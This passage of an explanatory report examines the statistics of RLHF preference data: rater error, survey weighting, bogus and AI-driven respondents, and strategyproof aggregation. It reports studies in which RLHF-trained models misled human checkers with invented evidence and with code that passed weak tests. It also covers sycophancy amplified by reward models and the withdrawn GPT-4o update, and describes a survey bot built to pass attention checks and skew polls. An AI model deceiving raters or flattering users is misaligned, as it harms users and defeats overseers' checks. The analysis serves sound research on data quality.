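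The losses in precision from weighting and random misreporting multiply. Raking reduced the earlier pool of 100 raters to an effective sample size of 51. If 20% of their choices also flip at random, the pool gives about as much precision as 18 equally weighted raters who always report their preference.

If some groups answer less consistently than others, weighting alone can rank two responses in the wrong order. Suppose two age groups are equally large in the target population, and 70% of younger people but only 25% of older people prefer response A to response B, so the true share for A is 47.5%. If younger raters report the wrong preference 10% of the time and older raters 30% of the time, the recorded shares for A are 66% and 40%. Weighting the groups equally gives 53%, which wrongly puts A ahead.

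Repeated questions can correct this. If raters in group $g$ repeat their choice with probability $r_g$, and a share $q_g$ of their recorded choices favour A, the corrected share is

$$\hat\pi_g = \frac12 + \frac{q_g - \frac12}{\sqrt{2r_g - 1}}$$

In this example, younger raters repeat their choice 82% of the time and older raters 58% of the time. The formula recovers 70% and 25%, which the developer can weight by population share. The formula assumes that everyone has a preference and sometimes misreports it at random. If some raters have no preference and choose at random, the divisor is $2r_g - 1$ rather than its square root, and the result describes only people with a preference.

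Dropping unstable raters changes whose views count. In PluriHarms, removing the less consistent half of raters would raise the average harm score by about 6.6 points. Demographic weights would probably not undo this, because the two halves have similar backgrounds. Removing these raters would have the same effect as opinion-dependent nonresponse.

Excluding even a few raters can matter in a small cell. If the developer drops three of the pool's ten older raters without degrees, the other seven need weights of about 5.3 instead of 3.7 to represent the same share of the population. The effective sample size falls from 51 to 39. Developers should recalculate the weights after excluding raters and compare the results with and without them.

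Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, and collecting 15 to 20 repeats per rater. In their example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 labelling budget. But 20 repeats are too few for a strict cut-off. If a rater's true rate of giving the same answer twice is 68%, there is about a one-in-six chance that the observed rate will be below 60%.

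Even 20 repeats per person is unrealistic for datasets like PRISM. PRISM's participants supplied about 40 preference pairs each, so repeating 5% would mean asking each person two questions again. That is enough to estimate how stable a large group's answers are, but not to decide which members to drop.

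## Errors that all groups of raters share

Survey weights change the balance between groups, so they cannot remove an error that every group makes to the same extent. Suppose raters compare a confident but wrong answer with a hesitant but correct one. If they all understood the subject, 30% of younger raters and 50% of older ones would still choose the confident answer, perhaps for its style. Confidence wins over another 15% of each group, so the recorded shares are 45% and 65%. With weights $w_g$ that add up to 1, true shares $\pi_g$ and a shared error $\delta$, the weighted average is

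$$\sum_g w_g(\pi_g + \delta) = \sum_g w_g\,\pi_g + \delta$$

If the groups are equally large, the true share is 40% and the recorded share is 55%, so the wrong answer wins. Changing the weights would leave the same 15-point error. Giving one group more weight would help if that group were harder to fool, but a group's share of the population is unrelated to how well it judges.

Common quality checks would miss the error too, because raters who all fall for confident answers agree with one another and repeat their choices when asked again. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* makes a similar argument about working conditions. If stress shifts everyone's preferences in the same direction, checking whether raters agree won't reveal the shift. The paper proposes ways to test this but has no data yet.

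### Approval without correctness

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) showed what can happen when a model trains on such errors. The researchers trained small language models with rewards that imitated human judgment, then asked people to judge answers from before and after training. Raters had three minutes to check answers to questions about a long passage, and ten minutes to check programs. The researchers knew which answers were right because untimed readers had already determined the correct answers about the passage, and the programming tasks came with thorough tests.

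| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, reward model trained on judgments of similar answers | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

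Correctness barely changed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports a drop of 1.8 points in the first row. The trained models defended wrong answers with invented or selective evidence, and wrote faulty programs that passed the few tests people tried.

Raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they were not trying less hard. Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the setup, made more errors after the model was trained, so the increase did not come from a few gullible people. The study had only 45 raters, and the programming reward only approximated how people check code. But when the researchers rewarded correctness itself, the models misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed rewards were the cause.

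### A taste for agreement

Raters also tend to like answers that agree with them. Researchers call a model sycophantic when it agrees with or flatters users even when they are wrong. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2025) reports two experiments on personal conflicts with 1,604 people. Participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality than answers that did not take their side. The sycophantic answers also made people surer that they were in the right, and this effect hardly changed after the researchers adjusted for demographics, personality and attitudes to AI. They don't report the same adjustment for the quality ratings, but the result suggests that the weakness is widespread.

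In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice.

People prefer agreement only up to a point. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) found that people rated moderately supportive answers above both critical and heavily flattering ones. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one model different instructions and tested its accuracy when a user kept pressing for a wrong answer. It was 81.9% accurate when told to be objective, 59.6% with no special instructions and 8.7% when told to be very sycophantic. People who used these versions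 to discuss policy or improve an email found the objective one less respectful and less satisfying, but did not rate the sycophantic ones above the ordinary one. The accuracy test used different conversations from the ratings, so people may have disliked the objective version's manner rather than its accuracy.

Training can turn a slight preference into a strong tendency. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a right one, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several replies made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the others.

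Even a small score gap can have a large effect (see the section on HUMAINE). Suppose a model accepts a false claim 20% of the time, and raters choose the answer that accepts the claim over the one that corrects it 57% of the time, which is a score gap of 0.3. After training with a $\beta$ of 0.1, the model accepts the claim 83% of the time.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, and three days later began withdrawing the update because it was too sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

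User approval also misled OpenAI when it decided whether to release the update. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version, and the standard evaluations looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy before release and went ahead because users had responded well. A preference for agreement could therefore influence both the model's training and the user trial that checked the result.

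OpenAI's account doesn't separate the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from the effects of the other changes, and the people who give these ratings are self-selected. But weighting the ratings by age or country would have helped only if some groups liked agreement much less than others.

### Checking a small part of the data

As the section on randomised response explained, the developer cannot tell from labels alone how often raters are wrong, and so needs outside evidence. Epidemiologists face the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. They address it by also giving some people a more reliable test. The equivalent for preference data is a checked subsample, a small part of the data for which someone establishes the right answer independently, for example by running the code or giving an expert plenty of time.

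Suppose raters approve 70% of a model's answers. The checked subsample shows that they approve 90% of good answers (their sensitivity, $q_1$) and reject 60% of bad ones (their specificity, $q_0$). The developer can then use the formula from the section on randomised response that recovers a true share from two error rates. Epidemiologists know it as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a paper from 1978. With $p$ for the approved share and $\theta$ for the true share of good answers, it is

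$$\hat\theta = \frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1} = \frac{0.7+0.6-1}{0.6+0.9-1} = 60\%$$

Of every 100 answers, 60 are good, and raters approve 54 of them. They also approve 16 of the 40 bad answers, for a total of 70 approvals. No device sets the error rates here, so the developer has to measure them. Statisticians call the denominator Youden's $J$. It is 1 for perfect raters and 0 for raters who cannot tell good answers from bad. Here it is 0.5, so dividing by it doubles any error in the approved share.

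Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a more general method. It starts with the average of all the ratings and adds the average difference between truth and rating in the checked subsample:

$$\hat\theta = \lambda\,\bar p_{\text{all}} + \big(\bar y_{\text{checked}} - \lambda\,\bar p_{\text{checked}}\big)$$

Here $\bar y$ is the true share of good answers and $\bar p$ is the approved share. With $\lambda = 1$, the example gives 70% + (60% − 70%) = 60%. A later version, PPI++, sets $\lambda$ to make the estimate as precise as possible, so it relies less on the ratings when they are less informative.

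The table shows the margins of error for 200 randomly chosen checks and a very large number of ratings.

| Method | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Checked answers alone | ±6.8 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±10.7 points |
| Prediction-powered, $\lambda = 1$ | ±6.4 points |
| Prediction-powered, best $\lambda$ (0.57) | ±5.7 points |

In this example, Rogan–Gladen is less precise than using the checks alone, while the best prediction-powered estimate adds as much precision as about 80 extra checks would. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) worked out when Rogan–Gladen is more precise than the checks alone. Their formula requires raters who are equally accurate on good and bad answers to be right more than 85% of the time. None of the seven AI judges they tested on Chatbot Arena comparisons was accurate enough.

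Rogan–Gladen does better when the checked answers come from a different batch. Suppose the developer checked an earlier batch in which 75% of answers were good, and the raters' error rates have not changed. For the new batch, Rogan–Gladen still gives 60%, while the prediction-powered estimate with $\lambda = 1$ gives 67.5%.

If the error rates change, Rogan–Gladen can be badly wrong. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used a language model to judge two others on biology questions. The first model was 4.8 points more accurate than the second, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Rogan–Gladen, with one set of error rates for both models, put it 33 points behind, because the judge was much worse at telling the first model's right answers from its wrong ones. Prediction-powered inference with separate checks for each model got the order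 right but estimated a lead of about 15 points.

### Who checks the checkers

Most recent applications correct AI judgments, treating human answers as the right ones. In *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, Divekar (2026) used 100 human labels to pick the best of three versions of a production system at Amazon, and a live trial confirmed the choice. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used Rogan–Gladen to correct an AI model's count of similar comments in reviews of scientific papers. The error rates came from 164 checked pairs of comments, none of them between two human reviewers, and the paper states that it did not test whether the rates apply to such pairs.

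In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) had language models imitate survey respondents. The average error was 35% to 86%, depending on the method, and fell to 3% to 5% after a prediction-powered correction with 100 human answers. But adding the simulated answers to the human ones improved precision only as much as surveying one to seven more people would have, on average.

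*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the method to public leaderboards where, as in HUMAINE, earlier results determine which models are compared next. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with human voters on 68% of about 55,000 arena comparisons. Correcting an AI judge to match those votes would also reproduce the voters' shared errors. Correcting human raters requires a check more reliable than the raters, such as the untimed readers and program tests that Wen and colleagues used.

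A corrected total also doesn't show which answers a reward model should score lower. To correct the model's training, the developer could apply the prediction-powered idea to the loss by averaging it over all the raters' labels, then adding the average difference, in the checked subsample, between the loss on the right label and the loss on the rater's label. If the subsample is random, the result on average equals the loss on correct labels. It would be very noisy with few checks, and it needs the same safeguards against memorisation as the corrected loss for randomised response.

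### Subtracting style

Checks are expensive, so some leaderboards instead adjust for features that they suspect of swaying voters. A style control adds the differences in length, formatting and so on to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_f \gamma_f\,\Delta_f\Big)$$

Here $\beta_A$ is the score of the model that wrote answer A, $\Delta_f$ is how much more of feature $f$ answer A has than answer B, and $\gamma_f$ is that feature's estimated effect. The leaderboard ranks models by $\beta$ alone.

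Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, applied this to about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website similar to Chatbot Arena. When they adjusted only for formatting, a typical difference in the use of bold text was associated with 19% higher odds of winning, enough to turn an even contest into 54% to 46%. After they also adjusted for length and language, the increase fell to 11%. Greater length was associated with 8% higher odds, and a more varied vocabulary with 17%. The full adjustment moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking.

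The researchers found no evidence that the adjusted ranking matches independent tests of ability more closely, as it should if the adjustment removed only bias. Across 38 models, the correlation with a broad index of capabilities was 0.72 for the raw ranking, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting and 0.64 after the full adjustment. The adjustment may also remove real differences in quality, because better models may format their answers better and longer answers may be more complete. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings.

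An effect of style may be a real preference or an error, depending on what the style does for the reader. A developer could randomly show people the same text with or without bold, then test what they understood. If bold text wins votes and helps people find the main point, subtracting its effect removes something they value for good reason. The effect is an error if bold text wins votes because people overlook more mistakes. Some cases are a matter of judgment, such as when people simply find bold text attractive.

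Shapira and colleagues similarly propose correcting for agreement by subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a user's false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that keeps sycophancy from rising above its level in the starting model. This method requires a program that can reliably detect both the false belief and the endorsement, and training may favour subtle forms of agreement that the program misses. They have not tested whether the penalty preserves the other benefits of training.

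### Error rates that go stale

Training on ratings changes the answers that raters will see next, whereas a poll barely changes the opinions it measures. Among wrong answers, training favours the ones raters are most likely to approve, so error rates measured before training can be wrong afterwards.

Suppose training leaves the share of good answers at 60% but makes the bad ones more convincing, so that raters approve 65% of them instead of 40%. That is about the size of the increase in Wen and colleagues' reading tasks. Overall approval rises from 70% to 80%. If the developer applies Rogan–Gladen with the old error rates, the result is

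$$\hat\theta = \frac{0.8+0.6-1}{0.6+0.9-1} = 80\%$$

The raw ratings suggest an improvement of 10 points, and the outdated correction doubles it to 20, although nothing has improved. With the new specificity of 35%, the formula gives 60% again.

The ratings have also become less useful. In the earlier example, they were worth about 80 checks on top of the 200, but now they are worth only about 20. As a model gets better at convincing raters, the developer has to rely more on the checks.

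To check repeatedly, the developer would draw a new random sample from the latest version of the model after each round of training, and also during long rounds. The sample should include extra answers that the reward model scores very highly, since training favours those, and the developer would weight them back to their true share. The developer would then estimate the error rates again and compare them with the previous ones. If 40% of answers are bad, detecting a rise from 40% to 65% in the share of bad answers that are wrongly approved takes about 150 checked answers per round, and detecting a rise from 40% to 50% takes about 960. The developer would need that many for each subject where the errors might differ.

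The people who check must not be open to the same persuasion as the raters. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who look through a few examples may be misled too. Where possible, a check should rely on something persuasive writing cannot affect, such as running the program or looking up the source.

### Where nobody can establish the right answer

Many questions have no such check, including what to say to someone who has quarrelled with a friend. A developer can still look for judgments that change when they shouldn't. One test that Naveed and Fain used gives a model each side's account of the same conflict and counts how often it tells both sides they are not at fault. Sometimes neither side is at fault, but a model that nearly always sides with the person asking is responding to who asks. A developer could test raters similarly by showing them the same two answers while varying the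 user's stated opinion. If their choices follow the user's opinion, they are rewarding agreement. The test wouldn't show which answer is better, and it would miss any error that stays the same in both versions.

Having people rate answers to prompts they did not write may also help. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that raters favour agreement partly because they share the user's mistaken belief. If so, the bias should be worst when people rate answers to their own prompts, as they do on Chatbot Arena and when they click thumbs up or down in ChatGPT. But outside raters know less about the user's situation.

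Another option is to ask people again later, when they have seen how the advice turned out. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the withdrawn update, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Later ratings should catch advice that obviously fails, but they are less likely to catch advice that changes how people judge the outcome. In Cheng and colleagues' live conversations, people who talked to the sycophantic model became surer that they were right and less willing to make amends. Someone who never apologises may lose a friend, blame the friend, and still rate the advice highly.

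## Raters who misstate who they are, pass the work to AI or vote to steer the model

Checking answers independently can reveal that raters were fooled, but survey corrections also depend on raters acting in good faith. Raters may misstate which groups they belong to, which makes demographic weights wrong, or submit AI-generated labels as their own judgments. Some may also choose answers tactically to change the model. Researchers and journalists have documented false identities and AI use among paid online workers, but the work on tactical labelling described here is theoretical.

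### False demographics

Some people who take opt-in online surveys make no effort to answer truthfully and only want the reward. Pew Research Center calls them bogus respondents. Its *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls from Bogus Respondents* (2020), based on more than 60,000 interviews, estimated that they made up about 4% to 7% of widely used opt-in samples. They tended to pick positive answers rather than random ones. In one Pew opt-in survey, 12% of adults under 30 claimed to have a licence to operate a nuclear submarine, which almost no American has. So did 24% of people who said they were Hispanic, compared with 2% of other respondents.

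Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, asked 11,114 people four trap questions to which the true answer is almost certainly no, such as whether they had visited the International Space Station. Ten percent said they had, and 18% said yes to at least one of the four questions. People who claimed to be Hispanic were 22 percentage points more likely to say yes to at least one than non-Hispanic White respondents. Mercer suggests two reasons for the gap. Researchers often look for young and Hispanic people, so claiming to be either gets a person into more surveys. Surveys also often ask about Hispanic ethnicity as a yes-or-no question, and bogus respondents tend to say yes.

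A few raters who lie about who they are can make up a large part of a small group. If 3% of a pool have the trait a study requires and another 1% falsely claim it, a quarter of those who claim it don't have it.

Weighting then amplifies the error from false answers. Suppose 100 of a developer's 1,000 raters say they are older and have no degree. Older people without degrees make up 40% of the target population, so each of the 100 raters gets a weight of 4 and everyone else gets 0.67. But 25 of the 100 don't belong to the group. Among genuine members, 30% prefer answer A, compared with 60% of the rest of the population.

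| The 25 impostors | Group's recorded share for A | Weighted total for A |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced by genuine members | 30% | 48% |
| Choose at random | 35% | 50% |
| 70% prefer A | 40% | 52% |

In the last row, the impostors put the wrong answer ahead. They move the weighted total by 4 points but would move an unweighted total by only 1. Each has about six times the influence they would have had if they had reported their age and education honestly.

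Screening can help, but a strict identity check may remove the wrong people. Before any screening, 7% of Mercer's respondents said yes to at least 10 of 15 unrelated questions, which hardly anyone could do truthfully. Removing everyone who failed a trap question cut this to 1%. When Mercer kept only people whose name and address matched a commercial file of registered voters, the share rose to 12%. The nearly half of the sample who agreed to give their details were four times as likely to give that many yes answers as those who declined. Some bogus respondents evidently gave details that matched a real voter, but those details may not have been their own.

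Removing false answers can also expose another error. Mercer's unscreened sample had Donald Trump and Kamala Harris tied in the 2024 election, which was close to the result. After screening with the trap questions, Harris led by 3 points. Bogus respondents were more likely to say they had voted for Trump, perhaps because he won, which hid a surplus of Harris voters among the genuine respondents.

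AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* also provides direct evidence of false identities among people who train AI. Its reporters went undercover in online groups that trade accounts on Outlier, a platform where workers produce training data. One trader in Kenya wanted a Spanish resident's phone number and identity document to open an Outlier account. Another worker said he used a Canadian's account and kept half the pay. In such cases, the account holder has passed the identity check, but the developer weights someone else's opinions by the holder's country and age. The report doesn't estimate how common this is, and at least one seller took the reporters' money without delivering an account. Outlier told the reporters that it verifies every contributor's identity and investigates suspicious accounts.

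### Answers from AI

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that uses OpenAI's o4-mini model to complete surveys without human help. For each survey, the program receives an invented person's age, sex, race, education, income, party and state. It records its earlier answers so that later ones are consistent, and imitates human reading times, mouse movements and typing errors.

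The program passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks and never claimed to have done something impossible, such as travelling to the moon. Some researchers try to catch AI with tasks that are easy for a model and hard for a person, such as reciting the US Constitution, but the program declined 97.7% of these. When Westwood instructed it to favour one party, it kept its assigned party affiliation and changed its other answers. Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 such responses could have changed which candidate led in national polls of about 1,600 people in the last week of the 2024 campaign.

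Westwood showed that a program can do this but did not show that many do. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) point out that completing one survey from a link is much easier than keeping an account on a platform that tracks identities, devices and past behaviour. One of these researchers works for Prolific, and another used to advise it.

Estimates of how many survey respondents are programs differ widely. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* tested 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. It flagged 11% to 16% of those on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and at most 1% elsewhere, and the flagged answers looked more like those of old-fashioned scripts than of modern AI. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the study's detector had correctly sorted 125 AI-completed and 124 human-completed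 surveys. Prolific built the detector and paid for the study, and Westwood objects that outsiders cannot examine it. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* used other tests and found failure rates from 6% to 41% across seven platforms, compared with 2.4% among people tested in person.

People who ask a chatbot for help are probably a more common problem. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a survey in mid-2025 with about 50 people in each version and recorded what participants copied and pasted. They suspected that 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk used AI, but could not confirm it. When they asked people on Prolific not to use AI, they detected no use. When they disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, suspected use fell but was still at least 27.5%, and 29% of participants gave useless answers such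 as "yes" to open questions.

Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from online workers, and 44 had seen answers they believed came from AI. Evaluating model output was the most common purpose of their studies.

Most of this evidence concerns surveys and writing tasks. A rater who only has to click A or B saves less effort by using AI than one who has to write. But they can still paste both answers into a chatbot and click the one it recommends, which leaves no AI-written text for the developer to find.

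### What AI answers do to the corrections

Attention checks catch people who don't read the question, so they can miss raters who give the whole task to a language model, which processes every word. They may still catch people who use AI for only part of the task. In Xu and Malkin's survey, 67% of suspected AI users passed a multiple-choice comprehension check, compared with 91% of the others, perhaps because the suspected users had AI answer the written questions and clicked through the rest. Repeating questions may work no better, since a model that gives the same verdict twice would look like a reliable rater.

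Weights cannot remove the AI's preferences if people in every group use it. Suppose a share $a$ of each group's labels come from a chatbot that chooses answer A with probability $m$, while a share $\pi_g$ of group $g$ truly prefer A. The recorded share is

$$q_g = (1-a)\,\pi_g + a\,m$$

In the first section's example, 70% of younger people and 30% of older people prefer A. If 30% of each group's labels come from a chatbot that picks A 90% of the time, the recorded shares are 76% and 48%. Weighting the groups equally then gives 62% instead of 50%. The gap between the groups also shrinks from 40 points to 28, so the developer would underestimate how much the groups disagree. An invented respondent causes the same problem, and its creator can make it worse by choosing a demographic profile with a large weight.

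List experiments may miss misconduct for a similar reason. Westwood's program never endorsed two statements on a scale measuring a desire for chaos, and Westwood suspects that the model's safety training was partly responsible. Such a program might never count a statement like "I chose the answer that agreed with me although the other was more accurate". If that statement is true of 35% of human raters, and 30% of respondents are programs that never count it, the list estimate falls to 24.5%. Careless people usually push the estimate up, so a sample with both could produce a plausible figure that isn't accurate for any group of respondents.

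### Why a rater might exaggerate

An honest rater reports a preference and leaves decisions about the model to the developer. But a rater who knows that the labels will train a model, and who cares how it behaves, may bring its behavior closer to what they want by exaggerating their preferences.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two raters and two options. To make it concrete, suppose one rater cares only about detail and the other only about warmth. Answer A has 0.5 units of each, and answer B has 0.75 units of detail and no warmth. The developer adds up the raters' scores and trains the model to give the answer with the higher total.

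| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Detail-lover's true score | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Warmth-lover's true score | 0.50 | 0 |
| **Total if both are honest** | **1.00** | **0.75** |
| Detail-lover's score when pretending to dislike warmth | 0 | 0.75 |
| **Total after the lie** | **0.50** | **0.75** |

The detail-lover is indifferent to warmth but can get the model to give B by claiming to dislike it. If raters chose between answers instead of scoring them, this rater could create the same impression by always picking the colder of two equally detailed answers. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, for one existing training method, a single rater who does this can, in the worst case, ruin the result for everyone else.

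Anonymity doesn't remove a tactical rater's motive to lie. Embarrassed raters lie because somebody might see their answers, but tactical raters lie to influence the model, and anonymity only makes that safer. Randomised response has the same weakness. It flips some of the tactical raters' labels, but the corrected loss restores those labels' average influence.

A large weight makes exaggeration more effective. If the warmth-lover has a weight of 1 and the detail-lover has a weight of $w$, the detail-lover's lie works when the pretended dislike of warmth exceeds $1/w - 0.5$, on a scale where the love of detail is 1. The dislike has to exceed 1.5 when $w$ is 0.5, 0.5 when the weights are equal, and only about 0.17 when $w$ is 1.5. In the earlier pool of 100 raters, raking gave older people without degrees nearly eleven times the weight of young graduates, so an exaggeration by one of these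 older raters would move a weighted average nearly eleven times as far as the same exaggeration by a young graduate.

In a pool of thousands, one rater usually has too little influence to make tactical labelling worth the effort. It is a more realistic worry when the panel is small or many raters coordinate.

### Taking the median of individual models

A method is strategyproof if no rater can get a better result by lying, whatever the others report. The median is the classic example. Suppose five raters want a model's warmth set to 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The average and the median are both 3. If the last rater claims to want 15, the average rises to 5, but the median stays at 3. That rater could move the median only by reporting a number below 3, which would make the model colder.

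Kleine Buening and colleagues extend this idea to reward models. They fit a separate reward model to each rater's comparisons, describing the rater's taste by one number for each of $d$ features of an answer, and take the median of each number across raters. Because the individual models are uncertain, they consider every set of medians that fits the data reasonably well and choose the language model with the best worst-case result across those sets.

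The uncertainty means that the method is only approximately strategyproof. If each of $k$ raters makes $n$ comparisons, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the most that rater $i$ can gain by lying is

$$C\,\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $C$ is a constant and $\kappa_i$ is smaller when the rater's comparisons cover a wider range of possible model behaviour. Making the limit half as large takes four times as many comparisons per rater. PRISM's participants supplied about 40 pairs each. Even with only ten features, the main part of the square root, $\sqrt{d/n}$, would be 0.5, and large reward models use thousands of features.

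The method also costs some of the benefit that honest averaging would bring. Ignoring smaller factors, the limit on this loss is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

Adding raters shrinks the first term but enlarges the second. A developer who doubles the number of raters needs four times as many comparisons from each, or eight times as many in total, to keep the second term constant.

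The first term is small only if the median taste is close to the average, which may not be true. If 60% of raters slightly prefer less detail (−0.1) and 40% badly need more (+1), the average is 0.34 but the median is −0.1. A model that follows the median would give less detail, even though the people who care most need more.

Both guarantees also assume that the developer can adjust each feature independently of the others, although in practice a more detailed answer is usually longer. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that without some such assumption, every strategyproof method can do $k$ times worse than the best model. In the worst case, the method has to follow one fixed rater's preferences or always choose between the same two options. All these results are mathematical, and the researchers did not test the method on real or simulated raters.

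### Voting one question at a time

Wojtowicz and colleagues stop people from gaining by exaggeration by ignoring how strongly they feel. For each question the model will face, every person counts as one vote for one of two answers. The developer can use any rule under which an extra vote for an answer never makes the model less likely to give it. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that all such rules are strategyproof if people's tastes are linear in known features. In the example with detail and warmth, each answer gets one vote, so under a fair rule the model gives each answer half the time. The detail-lover gains nothing by pretending to hate warmth, but the average total score is 0.875, compared with 1 if the model always gave A.

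A random dictatorship is one rule of this kind. For each question, the developer draws a person at random, with fixed probabilities, and follows that person's choice. Wojtowicz and colleagues showed that one model can reproduce the expected results, exactly or as closely as desired, so the developer needn't run a lottery for every question. As the section on HUMAINE explained, a random dictatorship can lose almost all the achievable benefit in the worst case, though the losses were limited in four real datasets.

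Ordinary pooled training is a version of voting by question if people always choose the answer they prefer and the training questions match those the model will face. The proof covers only the model as fitted to the labels, but developers often push the model much further towards the highest-scoring answers.

A random dictatorship can easily use survey weights as the probabilities of drawing each person, but the developer has to set them independently of what raters report. If weights depend on self-reported age and education, a young graduate in the pool of 100 could increase their influence roughly tenfold by claiming to be older and without a degree. Weights learned from the labels have a similar weakness, because a rater could choose labels that raise their own weight.

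Like Kleine Buening and colleagues, Wojtowicz and colleagues studied what raters could gain by lying rather than whether they lie. Their four datasets contain real people's choices, but the researchers used them to compare how well each rule would serve those people.

### Paying for truthful answers

Another approach is to pay raters in a way that rewards honesty even when nobody can check their answers. Paying them for agreeing with one another doesn't work, because a rater with an unusual opinion would earn more by guessing the popular answer.

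Peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, instead treats each report as evidence about what another rater will say. Suppose everyone knows that either 70% or 30% of people prefer answer A, and that the two are equally likely. A rater who prefers A should think that the 70% case is more likely, which gives a 58% chance that the next rater prefers A too. For a rater who prefers B, the chance is 42%. The developer turns a report of A into a forecast $f$ of 0.58 and a report of B into a forecast of 0.42, and pays

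$$1 - (x - f)^2$$

dollars, where $x$ is 1 if another rater reports A and 0 otherwise. If the others are honest, a rater who prefers A expects 75.6 cents for saying so and 73.1 cents for lying.

The reward for honesty is therefore only 2.6 cents. Raters can earn more if they all paste the pair into the same chatbot and report its choice, which earns each of them 82.4 cents. A scheme meant to encourage honest reports could thus reward raters for handing the work to AI.

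The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004, doesn't require the developer to know the likely shares in advance. Each rater gives an answer and predicts how many others will give it. The main part of the score is the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's actual share to the geometric average of its predicted shares, and a second part rewards accurate predictions. If 30% of raters say they prefer the crude joke but the average prediction was 20%, those who chose it score $\log(0.30/0.20) = 0.41$ on the main part. Those who chose the polite refusal, with 70% against a predicted 80%, score −0.13. Raters can expect to score best by answering honestly, because people who hold an opinion tend to expect it to be more common than others do, and should therefore expect other people to underestimate it.

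In 2012, Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec tested the Bayesian truth serum, a scoring rule that rewards honest answers, in a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists about questionable research practices. Those whose score affected a donation to charity admitted to more of these practices, especially the less defensible ones. This suggests the method may help with embarrassing questions, although more admissions don't prove that the answers were accurate. It is harder to use on preference data, because the score needs many answers to the same question and most pairs have only one label.

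Neither scheme deals directly with a rater who wants to steer the model, since that person may care more about the model's behaviour than about a few cents. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe proposals that use a different kind of payment, often based on the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism from auction theory, which charges people for the harm their influence does to others. In the example with detail and warmth, the detail-lover gains 0.25 by lying and the warmth-lover loses 0.5. A charge of 0.5 would make the lie unprofitable, and an honest report would incur no charge.

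Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical. To set these charges exactly, the developer would have to determine which model it would have trained without each rater. For a dataset like PRISM, that could mean about 1,500 extra training runs.
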